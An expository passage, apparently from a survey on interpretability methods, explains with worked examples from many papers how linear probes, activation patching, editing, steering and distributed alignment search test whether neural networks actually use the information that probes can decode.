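A linear probe also read the identity of the bracket on top of the stack (the most recent one still open) from the activations with 100% accuracy. The network uses this identity, since blocking attention to that bracket ruined its performance. To locate this step more exactly, the researchers changed an opening bracket so that the network chose the wrong closing one, then restored parts of the original run. Restoring the activations just before the second layer's attention corrected none of the errors, while restoring them just after it corrected all of them.

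Yet removing the direction that the probe used for this identity had a much smaller effect than blocking the link. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. This can't be quite right, because attention adds its output to the residual stream and the output layer reads only from there, so the identity of the bracket must pass through it. More likely, the removal was incomplete, and the output layer reads the identity from directions that the probe didn't need. If so, the same thing could have happened with depth and distance.

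### A truth probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* looks inside a single probe direction. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B, a language model, to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true, and took a published probe that separates true statements from false ones in the model's activations. They then split the activations into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large dictionary:

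h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each of the dictionary's 16,384 features has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which measures how active the feature is on the current input. The probe's reading w · h is roughly the sum of the terms fᵢ(w · dᵢ), so a feature with a large w · dᵢ can strongly affect the reading.

The researchers ranked the features in this way, and ranked them again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each one. The two rankings had little in common. Of the 100 features at the top of each list, 12 were on both, though chance would have given fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

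| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Shared by probe and model | 13% to 27% |
| Ranked highly only for the probe | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The 27% comes from a set of 54 shared features, and smaller sets had less effect. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, to 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Shared features still had the larger effect in every repetition, and the model always gave a valid answer. Removing the probe-only features changed fewer answers, but it moved the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared ones did.

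Removing the truth probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the model does use something along it. The experiment also shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of its direction matter. A feature can point the same way as the probe and still have little effect on the model, for example because it is rarely active.

It is less clear that the model uses these features as information about truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model originally answered "True" 710 times, but the rates still differ, at about 12% and 4%. The researchers' explanation is that the features supply evidence that a statement is true, but they might also just favour the word "True" as an answer. Replacement would be a better test, because one could make the model represent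 a false statement as true and a true one as false, then see whether both answers change to match.

### Concepts in a hierarchy

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, ran this kind of replacement on facts such as "Paris is part of France". For each possible parent, such as France or Germany, they estimated a direction in the activations for its members. They measured how often these directions identified the right parent. Then they edited the activations for "Paris" at every layer,

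h ← h + β‖h‖ (v_Germany − v_France)

where β sets the strength of the edit and ‖h‖ is the length of h, and counted a success if the model now gave Germany a higher probability than France. They did this in four models and five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The table gives the averages over the five domains, and the results for organisms separately.

| Model | Parent decoded | Edit succeeded | Parent decoded, organisms | Edit succeeded, organisms |
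|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Parents were slightly easier to decode from Qwen3 14B than from Llama 3.1 8B, but edits to Qwen3 14B succeeded much less often. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits along random directions of the same length succeeded only 0.14% of the time, so the choice of direction matters. For research topics, edits rarely worked in any model, with success rates from 0.12 to 0.19.

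Qwen3 14B most likely uses information about parents that lies in directions the method missed. Sakata and colleagues included only facts that every model had gotten right in a multiple-choice test, so the model must have some way of getting the answers. The choice of method makes a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 0.56 with Sakata and colleagues' directions, 0.35 with those of a standard linear classifier and 0.16 with simple averages of the members' activations.

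The researchers also checked whether editing one fact changes the facts that follow from it. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also placed it in Northern Africa instead of Western Asia, and in Africa instead of Asia. But across all locations moved to a country on another continent, the edit changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. So the continent often changed when the country did not. This suggests that the edit acts at least partly on the continent directly, rather than only through the model working out the continent from the country.

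### What a failed edit leaves open

A network can store the same information twice. Suppose the toy network with bits a and b stored a second copy of a, and its output layer read only the first. A probe could read a perfectly from the second copy. If a researcher used the probe to edit that copy, the output wouldn't change, and the researcher would conclude that the network doesn't use a, even though its output depends only on a.

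In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues found signs of duplicated information in BERT. They split its 768 activations into two halves and estimated how much each half reveals about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second 2.6, but together they contained only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

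To fix this, they switch off a random share of the probe's input activations at each training step. The probe can't rely on any one copy and has to learn to read them all, so an edit made through it changes them all. They tested this on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where the missing verb is "was" if its subject is the dog and "were" if its subject is the girl and the dog. Edits through an ordinary depth probe had little or no effect on BERT's choice, while edits through a probe trained with 40% of its inputs switched off had a much larger effect. The new probes also revealed effects in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, where earlier work had found none.

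Edits made with these probes change more of the activations, so some of their larger effect could come from unintended changes. But the edits shifted BERT's choice towards the verb that fit the new reading, which general damage would not do.

INLP is less vulnerable to second copies because it continues until no linear probe succeeds, but it can still fail badly. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used a task in which the network sees a sentence and a copy with one noun phrase swapped, and has to decide whether the first implies the second. "I ate no fruit" implies "I ate no apples", but "I ate fruit" doesn't imply "I ate apples". The right answer depends on two features together: which noun phrase is more general, and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as "no" does.

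In one model, INLP made both features nearly impossible for linear probes to decode, but accuracy on the task stayed at about 80%. Rozanova and colleagues then removed information about the right answer itself. The accuracy of linear probes trained to predict the right answer dropped from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell by less than 2 points. By the reasoning behind amnesic probing, this would imply that the model doesn't use that information to do the task.

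The removal was incomplete. Rozanova and colleagues describe the part of the model after the edit as a linear classifier. If so, that classifier was itself a linear probe that still succeeded on the altered activations, and INLP had stopped too early. Otherwise, it could have used information that linear probes can't read. The researchers suspect that the activations are highly redundant and that INLP removed too few directions. In another of their models, removing the answer did lower performance by 17 points.

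They also tried the opposite edit, keeping only the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the answer or for the two features combined, and it rose faster than with random directions. This edit therefore showed an effect where removal had shown none. But the results with random directions varied widely, and as few as three sometimes restored full accuracy. Keeping a concept's directions is therefore informative only when compared with keeping many different random sets.

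Even completely removing a concept from one layer can have little effect if later layers recover it. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT and then trained new probes on the layers above. When they edited one of the first seven layers, the later probes came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had evidently recovered much of the missing information, perhaps from neighbouring words.

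McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer. They also measured how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output for a different prompt. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers also lose whatever they were getting from the replaced layer. The fall was smaller for most prompts and layers.

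The reason was that later layers changed what they did. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. The late MLP layers, which normally push the score of the preferred answer down, pushed less. In effect,

fall in score = direct contribution of the ablated layer − compensation by later layers

Suppose a layer adds 3 points to the score of the right answer in the undamaged model. If the later layers add 2 points more than usual when that layer is removed, the ablation lowers the score by only 1 point and so understates the layer's contribution. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to cope with losses, so dropout can't explain why the later layers compensate.

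Removing several parts at once can reveal compensation. In a small experiment on subject–verb agreement, Sharma and colleagues trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Blocking the second layer's attention link from the verb to its subject reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth kept working because it also passed information about the subject through its first layer, and it failed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers.

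## Does the layer where a probe succeeds show where the computation happens?

Researchers often train a probe for a concept at every layer, plot the accuracy, and conclude that the network computes the concept where the curve rises or peaks. In an early and well-known example, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that BERT's layers roughly follow the traditional order of language processing, with syntax before meaning. The order held only on average, and individual sentences could depart from it.

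Part of the problem is the way researchers summarise such curves. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) describes one common summary. A probe gets access to the layers one after another, and Δₗ is its improvement when layer l becomes available. Then

expected layer = Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

If a probe gains 30 points at layer 3 and 10 at layer 7, the expected layer is 4, where the probe gained nothing. The layer where a probe peaks is no more reliable. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) examined two related grammatical contrasts in 13 language models, and the two peaked at different layers in every model. According to *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), later work has also suggested that some published layer effects come from word position and training dynamics.

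But even a perfectly measured curve would show only where a probe can read the concept.

### Four places

Suppose that layer 2 of an eight-layer network computes a concept and adds it to the residual stream. Layer 6 reads it to choose the output, and no layer ever removes it. "Where is the concept?" then has four different answers:

| Question | Answer | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the network compute it? | Layer 2 | Replace a component's output and see whether the concept changes in later activations |
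| Where do the activations store it? | After layers 2 to 8 | Train probes |
| Where does a later layer read it? | Layer 6 | Change the concept only in what one component receives |
| Where does an edit have most effect? | After any of layers 2 to 5 | Edit one layer at a time and compare the outputs |

A probe does equally well after layers 2 and 8, so a little noise could put the peak at layer 8, two layers after the network last used the concept. The layer where the curve first rises is more informative, and in this example it is where the network computes the concept. In a real network, though, the curve may rise too early, because a probe can compute the concept from simpler features before the network does. The rise may also show only that information was copied from another token. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a study in which language models doing arithmetic used attention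 to carry information from early to late layers, where MLPs then computed the result. A probe at the receiving token would improve when the information arrived, whichever layer had produced it.

Interventions can also fail to distinguish the four places. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They ran it on corrupted inputs and replaced the whole residual stream at one layer with its values from a clean run. This restored about 100% of the correct prediction at every layer, which they took as a sign of a highly distributed representation. But the later layers receive only the residual stream, so replacing all of it must restore the output in any such network, no matter where the computation happens.

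Smaller replacements are more informative, but the result depends on whether we restore components or corrupt them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. If we run the network on random words and restore one component at a time, only the neuron brings "Prize" back, because the head's output is useless without "Peace". If we instead run it on "Nobel Peace" and corrupt one component at a time, we find that both the head and the neuron are necessary. To find out which component uses which other component's output, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which changes the signal from one component to just one other.

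*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) replaced the residual stream at only the last token, one layer at a time, and warns that this identifies information available there, not necessarily where the network computes it. If replacing the residual stream at one token has no effect, other tokens may be carrying the information.

### Chameleon and BAGEL

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* shows how far a probe curve and an intervention curve can diverge. It tested chatbots and image models on two kinds of text-only problems. In the spatial problems, the model had to follow directions and say whether they led back to the start. In the others, it had to evaluate logical expressions made of words such as "True", "and" and "not".

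In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full activations distinguished navigation problems from logical ones with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers. This was easy, since the navigation problems mention left and right and the logical ones mention true and false. Removing a single direction, the difference between the model's average embeddings for text and for images, had effects that varied by layer. At layer 5 (counting from 0), it lowered the model's accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logical ones by 5.6. Navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, by at most 6 at layers 0 to 4, and not at all at layer 20.

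Part of the drop may come from unusable answers, since Chameleon-7B began at 42% on a yes-or-no task, below what guessing would achieve. But the effect is clearly concentrated in a few early layers, and the full probe did not show this.

A probe restricted to the removed direction reached an accuracy of 1.000 at layer 5, and the paper concludes that decodability and causal effect coincide there. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in layers 0 to 6 that direction was never more than about one standard deviation better than random directions, and its average accuracy was lower than in layers 7 to 15.

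BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, shows a different mismatch. In the understanding pathway, a probe on the corresponding direction reached 0.729 at layer 27, 2.65 standard deviations above random directions. Yet partly removing this direction from layers 21 to 27 did no more selective damage to spatial reasoning than removing random ones. Removing sets of up to 32 directions never hurt accuracy on spatial problems more than on the controls. With 16 removed, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial problems and 32.3 on the controls. The pathway may still use spatial information, but in directions that other tasks also depend on.

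To rule out differences in vocabulary as an explanation, the researchers trained more probes on navigation problems alone, to predict whether the directions ended ahead of the starting point or behind it. The probes were right 84% of the time at Chameleon's layer 5 and 83% at BAGEL's layer 27, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. In the other eight models, the probe was most accurate at the first layer tested. A network is very unlikely to have worked through a whole list of directions by that layer, so the probe was probably adding up simpler clues.

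Even the layer where an edit has the most effect depends on the kind of edit. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text–image direction at layer 8 cut accuracy on a task about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5%, but strengthening the same direction there changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

### Arithmetic with a known formula

In these models, nobody knows what the correct intermediate steps would be. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with an explicit formula. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

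answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For example, 200 in base 16 is 12 × 16 + 8, so the answer is 8 for D = 0 and 12 for D = 1. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes Bᴰ, divides N by it, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by B.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers with different random seeds on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base held out from training. Linear probes decoded every step of the formula. The table shows where each quantity was easiest to decode and how well a linear model could predict it from N, B and D alone.

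| Quantity | Best place | Probe's R² | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | Token for D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ, before and after rounding | Token for D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The order looks right, so someone with only these results could reasonably conclude that the network computes the quotient at the token for D and sends it to the output. But probes could already decode the intermediate quantities fairly well from untrained networks, which was one warning sign. For the quotients, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score.

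To test the suggested route, Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from attending to the token for D at chosen layers:

| Layers blocked | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.8% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.1% |

Attention in layer 1 reads the output of layer 0. The quotient is easiest to decode after layer 2, and attention can't read that state until layer 3, but the network barely needed the later connections. This doesn't show what attention reads, because probes could also decode the quotient from earlier layers.

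Patching shows whether this route carries the quotient or only D. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the D token with what they would have read there in another prompt, and changed nothing else. For example, the original prompt might ask for digit 1 of 200 in base 16, which is 12, and the other prompt might have 100 in place of 200. The answer should change to 6, the corresponding digit of 100, if the route carries the quotient, and stay at 12 if it carries only D.

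| The other prompt differs in | Original answer kept | Other prompt's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore read which digit to give, but nothing that depends on N or B. The quotient is present at the token for D, but the output doesn't get it from there.

A search for the connections that the networks need gave consistent results. The networks answered 93.4% of problems correctly with only about 28% of the possible attention links between positions. In the links that all three networks shared, N, B and D took separate routes and met only at the output positions.

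The quotient may be so easy to decode where the network has no use for it because, as Darade and Thorat point out, a transformer applies the same weights at every token. Weights that help to compute the answer at the output positions may produce related quantities elsewhere as a by-product. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so the network may well follow the formula there, even though it does not reach the answer by the route that the probe results suggested.

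### Where edits work best

Similar doubts arose earlier about where a network stores facts. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, starts from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. The largest average effects were in early and middle layers, so ROME, a method for editing facts, changes the MLP weights there.

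Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the layers that tracing picks out for a particular fact are the best ones to edit. For 652 facts, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with ROME's success at making GPT-J give a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation was −0.13. Across layers, layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

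Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing a fact, where tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". On this view, tracing finds where the activations carry a fact, but an edit elsewhere can still override it.

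In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested a method that uses probes to pick 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads and edits them to make its answers more truthful. With the method's standard edits, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched tuning the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

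A trained edit can add behaviour the head had no part in before, so this result counts most against edits that researchers optimise for the outcome they want. Darade and Thorat's patches could not be optimised in this way, because they used only values the network had produced itself.

Probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to where steering works as well. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, probed three models for emotions and pushed their activations towards one emotion at a time:

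| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The 26-fold gap in effect reported in the abstract compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Between single layers of the Qwen model, the gap was about sevenfold. The probe's best layer in that model was also the last, so there were no later layers for steering to affect. In MiniCPM, even steering at four layers had no clear effect, so its "best" layer may not be meaningful. Results from speech models are mixed. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering for speakers' gender in one model, but a correlation of 0.64 for age in another. Steering at a layer where a probe succeeds can also fail because later layers undo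 the change, as *Stories in Space* (2026) observed.

### What a localisation claim has to state

"The network computes the quotient at layer 2" is too vague to test. A testable version has to specify which of the four places is meant, the component, token position and layer, and the inputs and the contrast between them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping "The Colosseum is in" for "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while swapping it for its Italian translation finds those that handle the language. If the claim rests on a probe, it should also specify what kind of function the probe may compute, because differences between layers can disappear when nonlinear functions are allowed.

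The claim also needs a result that would refute it. Wang and Veitch argue that a location should at least do better than a random one, and a claim that the network computes something in one place only should predict that the same edit fails elsewhere. The hypothesis about the quotient met this standard once Darade and Thorat made it specific. If the output positions read N / Bᴰ from the token for D, then changing N at that token must change the answer, but it didn't. Researchers could use the same kind of prediction to test whether the network computes the quotient at the output positions instead. They would have to identify the part of the activations there that holds the quotient, replace it with the value from another prompt, and check whether the answer becomes the new quotient's remainder after division by the original B.

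## How can a whole algorithm be matched to a network?

The test suggested for the quotient uses a formula to predict how a network's answer will change after a swap. Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from one step to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the part affects the output in the same way as changing the variable.

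### Algorithms as causal graphs

For this purpose, an algorithm is a causal graph: a set of variables, with a rule for each one that computes its value from others. Take the task of deciding whether two pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. (Psychologists have given versions of this task to children and chimpanzees as a test of abstract reasoning.) An obvious algorithm for four inputs A₁ to A₄ is

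B₁ = "A₁ equals A₂"

B₂ = "A₃ equals A₄"

C = "B₁ equals B₂"

An intervention on the graph overrides one rule with a fixed value and recomputes whatever depends on it. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is false and B₂ is true, so C is "no". If we set B₁ to true, C becomes "yes".

Other algorithms give the same answers. One compares only the first pair in advance and does everything else in a single final step. Another copies the first input and leaves all the comparing to the end. We can't tell which of these a network follows from its correct answers, however many we collect, but the algorithms differ in what should happen when we change a value partway through the computation.

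To test those predictions, we need a translation τ from the network's states to the graph's variables, and a matching translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the graph. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in the chosen set,

τ(network's state after i) = graph's state after ω(i)

So it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the graph.

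Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, but replace some of its activations with those from a source input. They then run the graph on the same base input, with the corresponding variable set to the value it has for the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network and the graph give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input, because the swap then changes nothing.

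### A network that can be checked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that solves the pair task for bits. Its first hidden layer has two units for each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let D₁ = h₁ + h₂ be the size of the difference within the first pair, and D₂ = h₃ + h₄ the size of the difference within the second. After another hidden layer, the output is

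y = |D₁ − D₂| − 0.99(D₁ + D₂)

and the network answers "yes" if y is zero or less.

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes |

For bits, |D₁ − D₂| alone would be enough. The second term matters when the inputs are arbitrary numbers, because the numbers within each pair can then differ, but by different amounts in the two pairs.

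We match B₁ to the pair of units h₁ and h₂, and read it as true when the two are equal. We match B₂ to h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and leave the second hidden layer unmatched. For example, if the base input is (1, 0, 1, 1), then h₁ to h₄ are (1, 0, 0, 0), y is 0.01, and the answer is "no". If the source input is (1, 1, 0, 0), then h₁ to h₄ are all 0. Replacing the base's h₁ and h₂ with the source's gives (0, 0, 0, 0), so y is 0 and the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm predicts the same change, because B₁ becomes true and B₂ was already true.

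The prediction holds for all 256 combinations of base and source, and also for swaps of B₂ or of both variables at once. The IIA is therefore 100%.

The same network gives a different result if we match B₁ to h₁ alone. With the same base and the source (0, 1, 0, 0), the algorithm predicts that the answer stays "no", because the source's first pair also differs. But h₁ is 0 for this source, so replacing only h₁ makes all the hidden units 0 and changes the answer to "yes". Over all 256 combinations, the IIA for B₁ falls to 69%, although the network still gets every ordinary input right. A low score is therefore evidence against an algorithm only under a particular matching, and someone who had tried only this one might have wrongly rejected the algorithm.

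### Why trained networks need an alignment map

Here the designers gave each variable its own units. Training has no reason to do so, and trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to encode other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with two neurons. Their example network decides whether two statements p and q are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

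h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network answers "true" when its output is above zero, and is always right. A natural algorithm copies p and q into two variables and then combines them. If the base has only q true and the source has both true, swapping in the source's value of p should make the answer "true".

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
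| Base: only q true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source: both true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with the source's p, after rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping h₁ fails because both neurons contain some of p and some of q. But the hidden layer is just the input rotated by 20 degrees, so we can rotate it back:

0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

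−0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

If we swap the first of these quantities and then undo the rotation, the network gives the predicted answer. The original test failed only because it treated individual neurons as the natural units.

The rotation is an alignment map, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines as an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new quantities. The researcher divides these quantities into one block for each variable of the algorithm, plus a block for whatever the algorithm leaves out. The function has to be invertible so that, after a swap, the researcher can convert the quantities back into activations and continue running the network.

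A successful match gives meaning to whole blocks, not to the individual quantities inside them. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that re-describing the inside of each block in any invertible way preserves every match built on those blocks. Mixing different blocks can break a match. Suppose two variables are stored in separate blocks as bits x₁ and x₂, and someone re-describes them as y₁ = "x₁ differs from x₂" and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but reading the first variable now requires both y₁ and y₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so a researcher can no longer do it by writing a fixed value into one block.

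### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a suitable rotation by training. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the trained network, and the number of directions k that each variable will get.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations, and assign the first k rotated directions to the first variable, the next k to the second, and so on.
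3. Pick a base input, a source input and a variable. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both sets of activations, copy the variable's block from source to base, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Its output is the correct label for this example.
5. Adjust the rotation to make the network's output closer to that label, keeping the network's own weights frozen. Repeat over many examples, some of which swap two variables at once from two different sources.
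6. Measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

If w₁ to w_k are the directions assigned to a variable, the swap in step 3 amounts to

h′ = h_base + Σⱼ (wⱼ · h_source − wⱼ · h_base) wⱼ

With a single direction, this is the replacement edit used earlier for singular and plural subjects, except that the new value comes from a real run on the source input rather than an estimate of the label's typical value.

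Researchers originally chose the number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number along with the rotation. Step 6 matters because the rotation has many adjustable numbers. For a layer of 512 activations, the full matrix has about 260,000 entries.

### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network trained on the pair task instead of a hand-built one. Each object was a list of four random numbers. The three-layer network answered every test question correctly, even for objects it had never seen. They then ran the search for all three algorithms mentioned earlier and compared the rotations with two ways of matching variables to sets of neurons. The table shows the best IIA for each at the first layer. Chance is 0.50.

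| What the researchers swapped | Compares both pairs | Compares first pair only | Copies first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Best window of adjacent neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

For the algorithm that compares both pairs, the rotation revealed two variables that the sets of neurons did not. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the IIA was 0.88 with one direction for each variable and 0.97 with two directions each. It reached 1.00 with eight directions each, but the two variables then filled the whole layer, so the result for two directions is arguably more impressive.

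The comparison is a little unfair to the neurons. The search tried only windows of adjacent neurons and evidently missed better sets, since the neurons closest to the learned rotation did better for the first algorithm. The scores in the table also come from the examples used to train the rotation. But Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with a held-out test set and a more flexible search that added one neuron at a time. The rotations showed the same pattern, and sets of neurons again generally did worst.

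The algorithm that compares only the first pair is expected to score near-perfectly, because it is a less detailed version of the one that compares both. Any network that matches the more detailed algorithm also matches the less detailed one. A network can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, so we can't use IIA to single out one.

At later layers, the scores for comparing both pairs fell to at most 0.67 and then 0.53. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a nonlinear alignment map, the IIA was close to perfect at every layer. From the rotation results alone, one would conclude that the two relations are separate variables at the first layer and that the network has merged them by the third. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map, much as the layer where a concept becomes decodable depends on the kind of probe.

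### A relation, or the two things it relates?

In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word. For example, one was "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the other had "car" in place of "taxi". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable for whether the first word implies the second (every taxi is a car) and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. When each variable was matched to 256 of the 768 directions at layer 9, the IIA was 1.00.

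The researchers concluded that the block matched to the relation between the two words was a "data structure" containing the words and not their relation, though BERT had seemed to work out the relation by layer 9. They based this on a search inside the block for a smaller one, half the size, that held the identity of one of the words. They found one with an IIA of 0.98.

A layer can get a perfect score without having computed the variable. Suppose a network's hidden layer stores three bits, a, b and c, and its output is true when the truth of "a equals b" matches c. We match the variable "a equals b" to the units for a and b together. If we copy both units from a source, the output always matches the algorithm's prediction, because the next layer compares whatever bits it receives. The IIA is 100%, even though the hidden layer hasn't compared a and b. Probes have the same problem, except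 that the probe can do the computing instead of the network's later layers.

The hand-built network passes a stricter test. Its units h₁ and h₂ are both 0 for the pair (0, 0) and also for (1, 1), so they no longer contain the bits from which the relation is computed. In the trained pair network, Geiger and colleagues looked for the identity of the first object inside the block for the first relation, and the IIA was 0.51, no better than chance. They took this as evidence that the network encodes an abstract relation rather than just the objects.

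That conclusion may be too strong if it means that the layer has discarded the objects. Sutter and colleagues also scored about 50% when they tried to match the first object, even with a nonlinear map. Further experiments suggested that the map was too weak and that the activations still contained the object's identity. The identity could be outside the block for the relation, and the network could contain it without using it as the third algorithm requires.

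### What the method adds to a probe

DAS only chooses which directions to copy from one run to another. The network's later layers then produce the answer, whereas a probe has its own readout. DAS can therefore distinguish the two toy networks that no probe could tell apart. In both, a third hidden unit stored "a equals b", but only one network used it. Swapping that unit's value between runs changes that network's output and has no effect on the other's.

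DAS also tests how variables work together. A researcher could probe for B₁ and B₂ separately and find both without learning whether the network compares them. With DAS, the researcher can take B₁ from one source and B₂ from another, and the network passes only if it gives the right answer for that combination.

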